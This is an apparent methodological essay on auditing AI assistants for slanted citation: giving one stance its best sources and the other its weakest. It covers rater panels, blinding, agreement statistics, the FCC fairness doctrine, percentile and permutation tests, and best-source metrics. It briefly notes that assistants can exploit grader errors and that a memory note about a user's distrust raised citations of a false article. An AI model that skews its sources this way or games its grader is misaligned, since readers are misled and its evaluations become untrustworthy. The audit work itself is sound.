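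Within one question, the missing ratings may fall mostly on one stance. Newspapers might make most of the case for A, while council reports and academic papers make most of the case for B. A service that rates news outlets would cover A well and B badly. Discarding the unrated sources could remove B's best studies, and scoring them 0 would be worse. The auditor should report coverage separately for each stance, leave missing grades blank, and have people judge the unrated outlets.

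Social media platforms accounted for 29.0% of the unrated links in the AI notes and 41.6% of those in the human notes. Rating the platforms wouldn't solve this, because readers can tell almost nothing about who wrote a post from the platform's name. The same site can host a transport economist's summary of her own sales data and an anonymous complaint about parking.

The auditor also has to score the passage that the assistant cites. A long council report might contain a rigorous chapter on sales and a page of shopkeepers' comments, and an assistant could link to the report but rely only on the comments. Many citations point to a whole document, so the auditor has to match the assistant's sentence to the part that supports it. If the match is unclear, the auditor can score both the best relevant passage and the one the assistant seems to have used. A large difference between the two scores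 suggests that the assistant has made the source look weaker than it is.

### Choosing the raters

Somebody or something has to read those passages. The choices differ in cost, in how far the raters agree and in the kind of bias they bring:

| | Cost | Agreement | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet ratings | Lowest | Same grade for an outlet every time | Gaps in coverage, one grade per outlet |
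| Trained human raters | Highest | Depends on training and clear anchors | Opinions the raters have in common |
| Partisan panels | High | Often low between opposing groups | Loyalty to a side, which the auditor can measure |
| Language-model graders | Low | Usually high between repeated runs | The same mistake across many sources |

Suppose an audit covers 100 questions with 20 sources each. If three people each spend ten minutes on every source, the work takes 1,000 hours. To save time, they could score a random 200 sources, which takes 100 hours, and use a language model for the rest if its scores on those 200 match theirs closely enough. The auditor needs to check the match separately for stances A and B, because a model that agrees with people on average might still score one stance's sources too low.

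A language model grader can give the same wrong score on repeated runs. It may reward fluent writing or familiar outlets, and it may share the biases of the assistant it is grading, particularly if the same company trained both. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a weak grader credited many criteria that stronger models rejected. Training against a grader rewards an assistant for exploiting such errors. Graders from different developers are less likely to all share the same fault.

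A partisan panel deliberately includes supporters of each side. Similarly, Community Notes' bridging algorithm gives a note a high score only if people who have usually disagreed with one another agree that it is helpful. The algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and that viewpoint usually corresponds to left or right.

Li and Bakker's results show why the composition of a panel matters. On a scale from 0 (unhelpful) to 1 (helpful), AI notes scored about 0.1 higher than human notes among left-leaning and neutral raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. A panel drawn from only one of these groups would have found either a clear advantage for the AI notes or almost none. Raters scored whole notes but could also tag the sources. On posts with both kinds of note, when raters found a note at least somewhat helpful, they credited it with good sources an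 average of 58.2% of the time for AI notes and 51.2% for human notes. This difference is in the same direction as the one in the outlet ratings.

An auditor who copies the bridging algorithm should also collect the same number of ratings for every source, because the algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. The AI notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, mostly because X let the AI writer respond only after enough users had flagged a post. If fewer people rated B's sources than A's, the algorithm would make B look weaker in the same way.

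Another remedy is to have the same people rate every source in a question's pool. On the platform's own scores, the AI notes led by only 0.25 to 0.24. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes led by 0.21 to 0.18. The gap is still small, but it can't be due to one group of notes having more generous raters.

### Hiding the outlet and the stance

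Raters who recognise a newspaper may score its reputation instead of the passage's argument. To prevent this, the auditor can copy each passage into a plain document and remove the outlet, author, web address and design. The auditor can also remove the date, since currency has its own score. Someone else scores the outlet's reliability, and the auditor combines the scores afterwards.

Stance is harder to hide, because a passage usually reveals what it is arguing. The auditor can ask one group to label stances and another to score strength, and can replace names that identify the dispute, such as those of the city or the mayor who introduced the charge, but raters will often still guess. A better check is to write a second version of some passages with the direction reversed, so that a 4% rise in sales becomes a 4% fall and the conclusion changes to match. Each rater sees one version. If the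 reasoning makes equal sense in both directions and the passages score higher when they support A, the raters are favouring A. The check works only for passages that meet that condition.

Hiding which sources the assistant cited is easier and more important. The cited and uncited sources should look the same and appear in random order, because reading one source can change how raters judge the next. Li and Bakker couldn't tell which note on a post people had read first, and their raters knew which notes came from an AI because X labels them. After the rating, the auditor can ask raters to guess which outlet each passage came from and whether the assistant cited that passage. If they guess better than chance, the blinding has partly failed, and the auditor should report that with the scores.

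### Measuring whether raters agree

The auditor also has to show that the scores reflect more than individual taste. Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure that works with numerical scales, any number of raters and missing scores:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For scores like these, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same source, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole set. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, about 0 when they agree no more than by chance, and negative when they disagree systematically. A common rule of thumb is to draw firm conclusions only above 0.8 and tentative ones above 0.667.

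A high overall alpha can be misleading in this kind of audit. For example, two raters might score the arguments in two A sources and two B sources. For the A sources, one rater gives 4 and 3 and the other gives 3 and 4. For the B sources, one gives 1 and 0 and the other gives 0 and 1. The average squared difference between two scores for the same source is 1, and between any two of the eight scores it is 5.71, so alpha is 1 − 1 ÷ 5.71 = 0.82.

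Yet the raters put the sources in opposite orders within each stance. Alpha is −0.5 when calculated for either stance alone. The raters agree only that A's arguments are better than B's, which might reflect a shared opinion about the congestion charge. The auditor should therefore report alpha for each stance and each dimension, along with the number of raters and how they were recruited.

Averaging over more raters can compensate for modest agreement. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two raters' scores for sources of the same stance, the reliability of an average over $m$ raters is:

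$$\rho_m=\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho$ at 0.4, three raters give a reliability of 0.67 and five give 0.77. The formula assumes that raters make independent mistakes, so adding raters who share a bias won't remove that bias. Any remaining noise increases the number of questions the auditor needs to detect a difference between stances.

### Can anyone rate strength fairly?

Someone whose sources score low can reasonably question the auditor's right to rank sources. The retailers' association and the transport charity may score the same study very differently, and neither has to accept the auditor's score as neutral.

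American regulators faced a version of this problem under the fairness doctrine. Justice White, writing for the Supreme Court in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), described the doctrine as requiring broadcasters to discuss public issues and give each side fair coverage. According to the FCC's *The Handling of Public Issues Under the Fairness Doctrine* (1972), stations had wide discretion over the format, the time and who spoke for each side, and the main exceptions concerned election candidates.

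The FCC had seen that stations could abuse this freedom. In its 1949 report, it said that it was against the public interest for a station "to stack the cards" by deliberately choosing spokesmen for opposing views to favour one side, and that stations shouldn't deliberately prevent the other side from making an equally forceful case. But it gave no test of how forceful a spokesman is. It asked whether a station had made reasonable efforts overall, allowed for honest mistakes, and insisted that it could decide this without judging the merits of an issue. Its example was a station that gave airtime only to supporters of a bill in Congress. Counting the speakers on each side would catch that station but miss one that also invited a very weak opponent of the bill.

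The best-known attempt to prove bias by counting failed. *American Security Council Education Foundation v. Federal Communications Commission* (Judge Tamm, 1979) describes a non-profit group's complaint that CBS News was slanted on national security. The group sorted sentences from the 1972 *CBS Evening News* by viewpoint and found that 3.54% favoured doing more about national security than the government was doing, 34.63% supported the government's position, and 61.83% favoured doing less.

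The FCC dismissed the complaint without asking CBS to respond. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington overruled the FCC, but the full court upheld the dismissal in 1979, six to three. Tamm, writing for the majority, held that "national security" was not a well-defined issue. The group had combined arms treaties, the Vietnam War, relations with China and amnesty for draft evaders, though a view on one didn't necessarily support or contradict a view on another.

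In a concurring opinion, Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright also objected to using the Nixon administration's position as the midpoint. If CBS had covered Nixon and his opponent, George McGovern, equally in that election year, the count would probably have shown almost nobody wanting to do more. Wright thought a study could succeed if it covered a narrow issue, included only items that clearly bore on it, and didn't treat one government's policy as the centre. A stance-mix audit based on one precise question, with its shares taken from a search, avoids much of this criticism.

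The group had also complained about the quality of the spokesmen. Judge Wilkey's dissent in the same case reprints parts of the group's study, in which it alleges that CBS usually took hawkish views from people the network had already discredited and dovish views from apparently authoritative ones. The group's main example was President Thieu of South Vietnam, whom CBS often portrayed as corrupt, in contrast to the senators, scholars and religious leaders who spoke for the other side. The group supported this accusation of within-stance strawmanning with an analysis of the people CBS named and its own opinion of who was credible. The court never ruled on the accusation because it decided the case on how the group had defined the issue.

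The study's labelling process shows why independent scores matter. One reader labelled each news item, a second reviewed the labels, and a final reader made them consistent. The readers disagreed so often about the viewpoint implied by battlefield reports that the group kept only explicit opinions, which helped reduce 1,396 items to 274. Because the readers corrected one another's labels instead of each labelling the items from scratch, their final agreement is weak evidence that outsiders would have chosen the same labels.

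The case therefore doesn't show that rating spokesmen is impossible. The FCC also had reasons for restraint that a private auditor lacks. Tamm worried that stations would avoid controversial subjects if they had to defend every complaint. In the 1973 fiscal year, the FCC received about 2,400 fairness complaints and asked broadcasters to answer only 94. An auditor who publishes scores can't take away anyone's licence, although a government that made such audits compulsory would raise the same worry about free speech.

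To detect within-stance strawmanning, the auditor doesn't have to decide which side has the better case. It is enough to rank the B sources against one another and the A sources against one another, which requires less agreement between raters. Suppose rater $r$ gives source $i$, which takes stance $k$, this score:

$$x_{ri}=s_i+b_{rk}+e_{ri}$$

Here $s_i$ is the source's strength, $b_{rk}$ is how far the rater favours or dislikes stance $k$, and $e_{ri}$ is random error. The $b_{rk}$ term cancels when the auditor subtracts one B score from another by the same rater, but remains when the auditor compares an A source with a B source.

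For example, a supporter of the charge might add 10 points to every B source and take 10 from every A source, while a shopkeeper does the reverse. If two B sources start at 90 and 40, the supporter scores them 100 and 50 and the shopkeeper scores them 80 and 30, so both put the first source 50 points ahead. But if they compare a B source at 84 with an A source at 88, the supporter prefers the B source by 94 to 78 and the shopkeeper prefers the A source by 98 to 74.

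Real bias may be less regular, because partisans might be hardest on the other side's best source, which threatens them most. The shopkeeper might then rank B's careful sales study below the newspaper column. The auditor can test for this by comparing how supporters and opponents of the charge rank the same B sources. If both groups rank the study above the column, the auditor can use that ranking without knowing whether the charge harms shops. The auditor can treat any pair the groups disagree about as tied, but should leave the question out of the audit if they disagree about most pairs.

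## Comparing cited sources with others of the same stance

After listing and scoring the available sources, an auditor can easily see that the weak-B assistant cited A's best sources and B's worst. A quality-matched comparison measures this difference and tests whether chance could explain it. The auditor ranks each cited source among the available sources with the same stance, averages the ranks for each stance, subtracts one average from the other, and repeats this over many questions.

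### Turning strength scores into percentiles

A source's within-stance percentile is:

$$u=\frac{r-0.5}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pool sources with that stance, and $r$ is the source's rank among them, counting from the weakest. B's weakest source has a percentile of 0.5 ÷ 8 = 0.0625, and its strongest has 7.5 ÷ 8 = 0.9375. Subtracting 0.5 from the rank makes the average percentile of any whole pool exactly 0.5, so an assistant that picked sources at random would average about 0.5 for both stances. Tied sources each get the average of their ranks.

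| | Percentiles for A | Average for A | Percentiles for B | Average for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong-B assistant | 0.958, 0.875, 0.792 | 0.875 | 0.938, 0.813 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Weak-B assistant | 0.958, 0.875, 0.792 | 0.875 | 0.188, 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

The strong-B assistant's two averages match because it cites the same fraction of each pool. An assistant that cites the best $n$ of $N$ sources averages $1-n/(2N)$, which is 0.875 when it cites a quarter of them. If it cited B's best four sources instead of its best two, its B average would fall to 0.75, although it would still have passed over no B source for a worse one. When the fractions differ, the auditor can rescale the average:

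$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\bar u-0.5}{0.5-n/(2N)}$$

The result is 1 if the assistant cited the best sources it could, −1 if it cited the worst, and about 0 if it chose at random. The weak-B assistant scores 1 for A and −1 for B. If an assistant cites every source for a stance, the formula divides zero by zero, because the assistant made no choice.

### Why comparing raw strength misleads

Comparing the average strength of the cited A and B sources can mislead an auditor when the research supporting one stance is poorer. Suppose every B source scores 30 points less than in the original example, so that B's best two sources score 60 and 54. An assistant that cites them, along with A's best three, has an average strength of 57 for B and 87.7 for A. An auditor who compared those averages would accuse it of slant, although it could not have chosen better. Its percentiles are still 0.875 for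 both stances, because taking 30 points from every B source doesn't change their order.

Comparing raw strength scores can also miss a slant. If every A source's score is cut to 40% of its original value and the B scores stay the same, the weak-B assistant's A sources average 35.1 and its B sources average 35.5. The two sides look about equally well sourced, even though the assistant cited the strongest A sources and the weakest B sources.

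Researchers who study discrimination call this problem infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains it with police searches of cars. Suppose some white drivers have a 75% chance of carrying contraband, some black drivers have a 50% chance, and all other drivers have a 1% chance. If officers search every driver with at least a 10% chance, they will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers. The officers apply the same rule to everyone, but the lower success rate makes it look as if they search black drivers on weaker evidence.

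Simoiu and colleagues also construct two cases with identical search rates and success rates. Officers apply a lower search threshold to the first group of drivers in one case and to the second group in the other, so nobody could tell from these rates which group the officers treated unfairly. The researchers therefore built a statistical model to estimate the thresholds. When they applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they found that success rates could mislead in practice. A citation auditor has an easier job because they can read and score the sources the assistant left out, whereas the police don't know what was in the cars they didn't search.

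Percentiles have weaknesses of their own. Suppose an assistant cites every source with a strength above 50. With the poorer B research, it would cite nine A sources and two B sources, with average percentiles of 0.625 and 0.875. Percentiles alone would suggest that it favours B, though it treats every source alike. Its selectivity is 1 for both stances, so the rescaled measure gives the right answer. (The assistant would still fail a stance-mix audit, with 82% of its citations for A against a baseline of 60%.)

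Percentiles also ignore how far apart the sources' scores are. If all eight B sources scored between 78 and 82, citing the worst two would still give an average percentile of 0.125, but readers would lose almost nothing. The auditor should also report the difference in points, such as the weak-B assistant's 27.75-point shortfall for B.

### Could the weak pair be a coincidence?

The statistical test is based on an experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024), a review of such tests, retells it. A colleague claimed she could tell whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose which four cups had the milk first, so someone who couldn't taste the difference would have a 1 in 70 chance of sorting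 them all correctly.

The pair scoring 40 and 31 is the weakest of the 28 possible pairs of B sources, so an assistant choosing at random would cite it with probability 1/28, or 0.036. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme under the null hypothesis, which here is random choice. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

One question leaves very little room for error. If the assistant had cited the second-weakest pair, the sources scoring 52 and 31, the p-value would have been 2/28, or 0.071. The calculation also assumes that the auditor decided in advance to look for weak B sources. If the auditor would have been just as suspicious of weak A sources, a simple correction is to double the p-value to 0.071. An auditor who checked 28 such questions should expect to find about one weakest possible pair by chance.

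### Choosing the null hypothesis

The 1-in-28 result compares the assistant with a random draw from the pool. This is a low standard, because an assistant that chooses carefully for A and carelessly for B can meet it while giving readers a lopsided answer.

Suppose an assistant cites A's three best sources and the B sources scoring 70 and 61. The cited B sources' percentiles average 0.5. Of the 28 possible pairs of B sources, 16 are at least this weak, so the p-value is 0.57 and the B citations look like a random draw, even though the assistant has given readers the best A sources and only mid-ranked B sources.

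To detect this, the auditor tests the gap between the stances. This assistant's gap is 0.375, and 391 of the 6,160 possible selections have a gap at least that large, so the p-value is 0.063. That is just short of significance for one question, but the evidence would soon build up if the pattern continued across questions. The weak-B assistant's gap is 0.75, and only one selection has a gap that large, so the p-value is 0.00016. This is much smaller than 1/28 because the test also takes into account how well the assistant chose for A.

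Reshuffling the citations for both stances tests whether the assistant chose them at random, but the null hypothesis that matters most to readers is that it was equally selective for both stances. If it was, and the two stances have similar pools and citation rates, a gap of a given size should favour A as often as B. The auditor can test this by collecting one gap per question, reversing the signs of the gaps in every possible combination, and counting how often the total is at least as large as the real total. Ritzwoller and colleagues describe the same method for measuring how households' circumstances change after a new policy.

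Suppose eight questions give gaps of 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and −0.05, where positive numbers mean stronger sources for A. Their total is 1.35. Of the 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs, only three give a total of 1.35 or more, so the p-value is 3/256, or 0.012. With fewer than five questions, this test can't produce a p-value below 0.05 even if every gap favours A.

My main null hypothesis would be that the assistant is equally selective when choosing sources for each stance, because readers lose out whenever it chooses better sources for one stance than the other.

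A result below the random-draw level is a more serious finding, because careless searching alone would not normally produce sources below the average for their stance. The auditor should report both results. Neither result shows why the gap exists, since B's best studies might be behind paywalls, for example.

### Combining many questions

To test whether the citations across many questions could be a random draw, the auditor keeps each question's pool of sources and number of citations per stance fixed. A program then picks that number of sources at random for each stance and recalculates the average gap across all the questions. Ten questions like the congestion charge example have about 8 × 10³⁷ possible selections, so the program tries a random sample of perhaps 9,999.

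If $b$ of $m$ random selections have a gap at least as large as the assistant's, the p-value is:

$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

Many researchers leave out the two 1s. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this makes p-values too small. For example, a geneticist who tested 30,000 genes this way with 1,000 reshuffles each would get about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect. Correcting for multiple tests could not remove them, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. An auditor comparing many assistants on many topics could make the same mistake. With the 1s included, the smallest possible p-value from 9,999 reshuffles is 0.0001.

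The program should swap sources only within the same question and stance, because differences between groups can otherwise hide a real effect. *When Do Generalized Permutation Tests Achieve Optimal Power?* (2026) demonstrates this with simulations that divide the data into two groups, vary the distance between their averages, and measure power, the probability that a test detects a real effect. Reshuffling within each group gave a power of about 0.43 however far apart the averages were. Reshuffling everything together gave 0.43 when the averages were equal, 0.21 when each was one standard deviation from the midpoint, and almost zero at 2.5. Raw strength scores would have the same problem if some questions had much better sources than others. Percentiles reduce the problem by putting every question on the same scale.

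Another shortcut, pooling the cited percentiles from every question and shuffling the A and B labels among them, can give the wrong rate of false alarms. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (Chung and Romano, 2013) shows that such a test is exact only if both groups have the same distribution, not just the same average. Suppose 60% of citations are for A, and the percentiles have a standard deviation of 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. In a large sample, a one-sided test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them about 8% of the time. The paper's remedy is to divide the gap by its estimated standard error, both for the real data and after each shuffle.

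The auditor also has to decide which stance counts as A on each question. If an assistant favours the left on half the questions and the right on the other half, the gaps could cancel out. The auditor could make A the position that one party supports to look for a political slant, or the position that the user supports to look for flattery. If there is no obvious way to line up the questions, the auditor can add up the absolute values of the gaps, as *An Empirical Comparison of Parametric and Permutation Tests for Regression Analysis* (2017) describes for experiments divided into groups. This sum can show that an assistant treats stances unequally, but not that it consistently favours one political side.

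### How many citations the test needs

The weak-B assistant is an extreme case. A milder one is an assistant that finds two suitable B sources each time and cites the weaker. To work out how much data the auditor would need to detect this, it helps to convert percentiles into normal scores:

$$z=\Phi^{-1}(u)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction $u$ of the area to its left. A percentile of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.125 becomes −1.15. In a large pool, the scores of randomly chosen sources have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Impact of Rank-Based Normalizing Transformations on the Accuracy of Test Scores* compares four ways of converting ranks to normal scores in simulations. Rankit, which uses the same percentile formula as this test, was the most accurate.

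If an assistant always cites the weaker of two random sources, its average normal score is $-1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or −0.56, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-1/\pi}$, or 0.83. The number of independent citations needed is approximately:

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma_0+0.84\,\sigma_1}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the fall in the average score, $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation if the assistant chooses at random, and $\sigma_1$ is the standard deviation if it cites the weaker source. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5% for a two-sided test, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For this assistant:

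$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times1+0.84\times0.826}{0.564}\right)^2\approx22.1$$

The auditor therefore needs about 23 B citations. If half the variance in the scores comes from noise, such as disagreement between raters, the fall shrinks to 0.564 ÷ √2 = 0.40 standard deviations, and the standard deviation under the assistant's actual behaviour rises to 0.92. The auditor then needs 47 B citations.

| Test for an assistant that cites the weaker of two B sources | Independent citations needed |
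|---|---|
| B against a random draw, perfect scores | 23 |
| B against a random draw, one-third of the variance is noise | 35 |
| B against a random draw, half of the variance is noise | 47 |
| B against A, when the assistant chooses A sources at random | 47 for each stance |
| B against A, when it cites the stronger of two A sources | 12 for each stance |

The last two rows assume perfect scores. Comparing B with A doubles the data needed for B if the assistant chooses its A sources at random, because their variation adds noise. But if the assistant also chooses good sources for A, the gap is twice as large and much easier to detect.

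These figures assume large pools. In a pool of eight, an assistant that cites the weaker of two different sources scores 0.65 standard deviations below a random choice, and about 16 citations would be enough to detect it. An auditor testing six assistants could keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% by setting the threshold for each at 0.05 ÷ 6 = 0.0083, which would raise the number of citations needed from 23 to 35.

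Citations in the same answer usually aren't independent. If a search misses B's best studies, all the B citations are likely to be weak. When each question has $m$ citations for B and $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores, the auditor multiplies the number of citations by:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With two B citations per question and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1.3. The 23 citations become 30 (from 15 questions), and the 47 become 62 (from 31 questions). A pilot study can estimate the correlation.

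Repeating a question adds much less information than asking a new one. If an auditor asks about the congestion charge ten times and gets two B citations each time, and the correlation among all 20 citations is 0.5, they are worth only 20 ÷ 10.5 = 1.9 independent citations. Repetition shows how consistently the assistant answers that question, but the auditor needs new questions to find out whether the pattern is general. For the final test, averaging the repeated answers and counting each question once is safest.

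### Comparing whole distributions

Averages can match even when an assistant chooses sources very differently for the two stances. Suppose each stance has eight sources on every question. An assistant's A citations are split evenly between the two middle sources, at percentiles 0.4375 and 0.5625, while its B citations are split evenly between the weakest and the strongest, at 0.0625 and 0.9375. Both average 0.5, so the gap is zero, even though half the B citations are to the weakest source available.

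Three common measures compare the whole distributions. In these formulas, $F_A(x)$ is the share of A citations with a percentile of $x$ or less, and $F_B(x)$ is the same share for B:

$$KS=\max_x|F_A(x)-F_B(x)|\qquad W=\int_0^1|F_A(x)-F_B(x)|\,dx$$

$$MMD^2=E[k(a,a')]+E[k(b,b')]-2E[k(a,b)]$$

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, $KS$, is the largest difference between the two shares. It is 0.5 in this example. The Wasserstein distance, $W$, is the average distance the citations would have to move to make the distributions match. Here it is 0.375. The maximum mean discrepancy, $MMD$, compares the similarity of citations within each stance with their similarity across stances. The auditor chooses the function that measures how similar two citations are, called a kernel, $k$.

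The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic ignores how far apart the citations' percentiles are. Suppose an assistant always cites the best of twelve A sources and the best of eight B sources. Their percentiles are always 0.958 and 0.938, so $KS$ takes its maximum value of 1, while the Wasserstein distance is only 0.02. An auditor who relied on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would mistake a difference in pool size for a slant.

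Maximum mean discrepancy depends on the kernel. With a bell-shaped kernel of width 0.25, the squared discrepancy in the example with equal averages is 0.98. With a width of 5, it is about 0.00004, because a very wide kernel mostly compares averages. The auditor should therefore set the width before seeing the results. The measure's advantage is that it can compare several scores at once. For example, it could detect that an assistant's weak A sources are out of date while its weak B sources are unreliable, even if their total scores are the same. *Doubly Robust Kernel Statistics for Testing Distributional Treatment Effects* (2022) uses a kernel test and reshuffles only within groups of comparable data, as an auditor would within each question and stance.

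None of these three measures shows which stance has the weaker sources. Because they are sensitive to many kinds of difference, they also tend to need more data than a comparison of averages to detect a simple fall in strength. The auditor can use the average gap as the main test and one of these three as a check, preferably the Wasserstein distance, since it is in the same units as the gap.

All these tests can miss the omission of one important source. If the strong-B assistant cited the B source scoring 78 instead of the one scoring 90, its average percentile for B would fall only from 0.875 to 0.75, even if the missing study was the best evidence in the debate. Detecting such an omission requires a strongest-source comparison.

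### How close published studies come

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, plotted the reliability and political leaning of cited outlets together, which neither Yang nor Zhang and colleagues did. They tested 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had rated. Web search helped the GPT models considerably, and summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles helped nearly all the models.

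The researchers gave each outlet cited by the search-enabled GPT models a reliability score and a political leaning score. The reliability scores came from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites from 0 to 100, and the leaning scores were the same kind of Twitter-based scores that Yang used. The most common combination was a reliability of 100 and a leaning of −0.3, which is slightly to the left. PolitiFact has the same scores. The models generally cited left-leaning outlets with high reliability scores, and this remained true when the researchers removed PolitiFact and when they used a different set of reliability ratings.

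A joint plot shows whether the right-leaning outlets a model cites are less reliable than the left-leaning ones. If they are, the plot doesn't show whether the model passed over better right-leaning sources or had few to choose from. DeVerna and colleagues say the left-leaning mix may reflect a link between accuracy and political leaning in the available sources.

To turn this study into a quality-matched comparison, the researchers would need to label whether each cited page supports or disputes the claim, instead of using its outlet's politics. They would also need a pool of other pages on each side of the claim, and strength scores for the pages themselves. They could then calculate percentiles within each claim and stance. Many of the claims wouldn't be suitable. For example, there is unlikely to be a good source supporting the claim that every McDonald's french fry comes from potatoes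 grown on farmland owned by Bill Gates. The 907 claims that PolitiFact rated half true would be a better place to start. Fifty of them would be more than enough for the mild case in the power calculation, but with 20 sources per claim, raters would have to score 1,000 pages.

*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) comes closer to having a pool because it compares the sources in Google's AI Overviews with the ordinary search results for the same query. An auditor could use the ordinary results as part of the pool. But it also reports credibility and political leaning separately, and its ratings cover only 18.7% of the domains in AI Overviews and 20.8% of those in ordinary results.

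In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) fixed the pool of sources in advance by giving six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same ten search results for each of five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Nine came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, three of each, and the tenth promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. He then tested whether a short note about the user, stored in the assistant's memory, changed which sources it cited. For the statistical test, he paired each answer with one produced without the note and randomly swapped the labels within pairs 100,000 times.

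Adding a note that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity raised the share of answers citing the false article by an average of 6.3 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5.5, the share rose from 24% to 54%, while the three OpenAI models never cited the article. The quality of an assistant's sources can depend on the information it has about the user, so an auditor who tests only a blank account may miss a gap that some users would encounter.

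Percentiles would be easy to calculate for Hagar's fixed pool once raters had scored the articles and labelled their stances. But without a note, the Claude models cited an average of 6.4 to 7.3 of the ten sources, which limits how much their average percentiles can vary. If an assistant cites seven of the ten, its average percentile over the whole pool must be between 0.35 and 0.65, compared with 0.15 to 0.85 if it cites three. A small pool also limits the evidence from one question. If a stance has three sources and the assistant cites only the weakest, the p-value is 1/3, and the assistant would have to do the same on three questions in a row to lower it to 1/27, or 0.037.

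## Comparing the strongest sources on each side

Leaving out a single source lowers an assistant's average percentile only slightly, even if that source is far better than any other for its stance. In a strongest-source comparison, the auditor catches this omission by checking whether the assistant cited the best available sources for each stance.

### Why judge a stance by its best sources?

Readers who want to know whether a stance is true need its best source more than a typical one. A bad argument for the congestion charge doesn't weaken a good one, and a critic who refutes ten blog posts hasn't refuted a careful study of sales.

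Average scores don't show whether a side's strongest source is included. In the original pool, the B sources scoring 90 and 31 average 60.5, and those scoring 70 and 52 average 61. The averages are nearly equal, but only the first pair includes B's best study.

The principle has limits on questions of fact, because evidence accumulates. Five decent studies from different cities that all find no loss of trade may support B better than one excellent study from a single city, whose result could be a fluke. If someone has published a good review of the five, that review will probably be B's best source, so checking that one source is enough. If nobody has, the auditor should check the top few sources. The best study may also be too technical for most readers, in which case the auditor can accept a clear, detailed summary of it instead.

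### Measuring what the assistant passed over

The simplest measure is the best-source gap, which is the difference in strength between the best available source for a stance and the best one the assistant cited:

$$G=\max_{i\in P}s_i-\max_{i\in C}s_i$$

Here $P$ is the pool of sources for that stance, $C$ is the set the assistant cited, and $s_i$ is the strength of source $i$. The weak-B assistant's strongest cited B source scores 40, so its gap for B is 90 − 40 = 50. Its gap for A is 0.

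Top-source recall is the share of the top few sources that the assistant cited:

$$R_h=\frac{|C\cap T_h|}{\min(h,n)}$$

The set $T_h$ contains the $h$ strongest sources for the stance, and $n$ is the number of sources for that stance the assistant cited. Dividing by the smaller of $h$ and $n$ means an assistant with room for only two B sources can still score 1 when the auditor looks at the top three. The weak-B assistant cited none of B's top three, so it scores 0.

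Two more measures come from Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich (2019), in *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints*. They call a selection in-group fair if it rejects no member of a group in favour of a weaker member of the same group. Their IGF-Ratio divides the strength of the weakest cited source by the strength of the strongest omitted one:

$$\text{IGF-Ratio}=\frac{\min_{i\in C}s_i}{\max_{i\in P\setminus C}s_i}$$

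If the weakest cited source is stronger than every omitted source, the ratio counts as 1. IGF-Aggregated takes more of the list into account:

$$\text{IGF-Aggregated}=\min_{i\in C}\;\frac{\sum_{j\in C,\,s_j\ge s_i}s_j}{\sum_{j\in P,\,s_j\ge s_i}s_j}$$

For each cited source, the auditor adds up the strengths of all cited sources at least that strong, then divides by the total strength of all sources in the pool at least that strong. The score is the lowest of these fractions. For the weak-B assistant, the fraction is 40 ÷ 475 = 0.08 for the source with strength 40 and 71 ÷ 506 = 0.14 for the source with strength 31, so the score is 0.08.

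| Cited for B | Best-source gap | Top-three recall | IGF-Ratio | IGF-Aggregated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 84 (strong-B assistant) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 84, 78 | 6 | 1 | 78 ÷ 90 = 0.87 | 84 ÷ 174 = 0.48 |
| 90, 31 | 0 | 0.5 | 31 ÷ 84 = 0.37 | 121 ÷ 506 = 0.24 |
| 40, 31 (weak-B assistant) | 50 | 0 | 31 ÷ 90 = 0.34 | 40 ÷ 475 = 0.08 |

An assistant can bring the best-source gap to zero by citing B's best study and filling B's other place with the worst page it can find. Both in-group fairness measures stay low when it does this. The harm from citing the page scored 31 beside the study scored 90 depends on how readers react to weak evidence.

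The two fairness measures have different faults. IGF-Ratio depends so heavily on the weakest citation that it barely separates an assistant that cited B's best study (0.37) from one that cited neither of B's good ones (0.34). IGF-Aggregated separates them clearly but heavily penalizes near misses, giving only 0.48 to an assistant that cites the sources scored 84 and 78, although readers lose very little.

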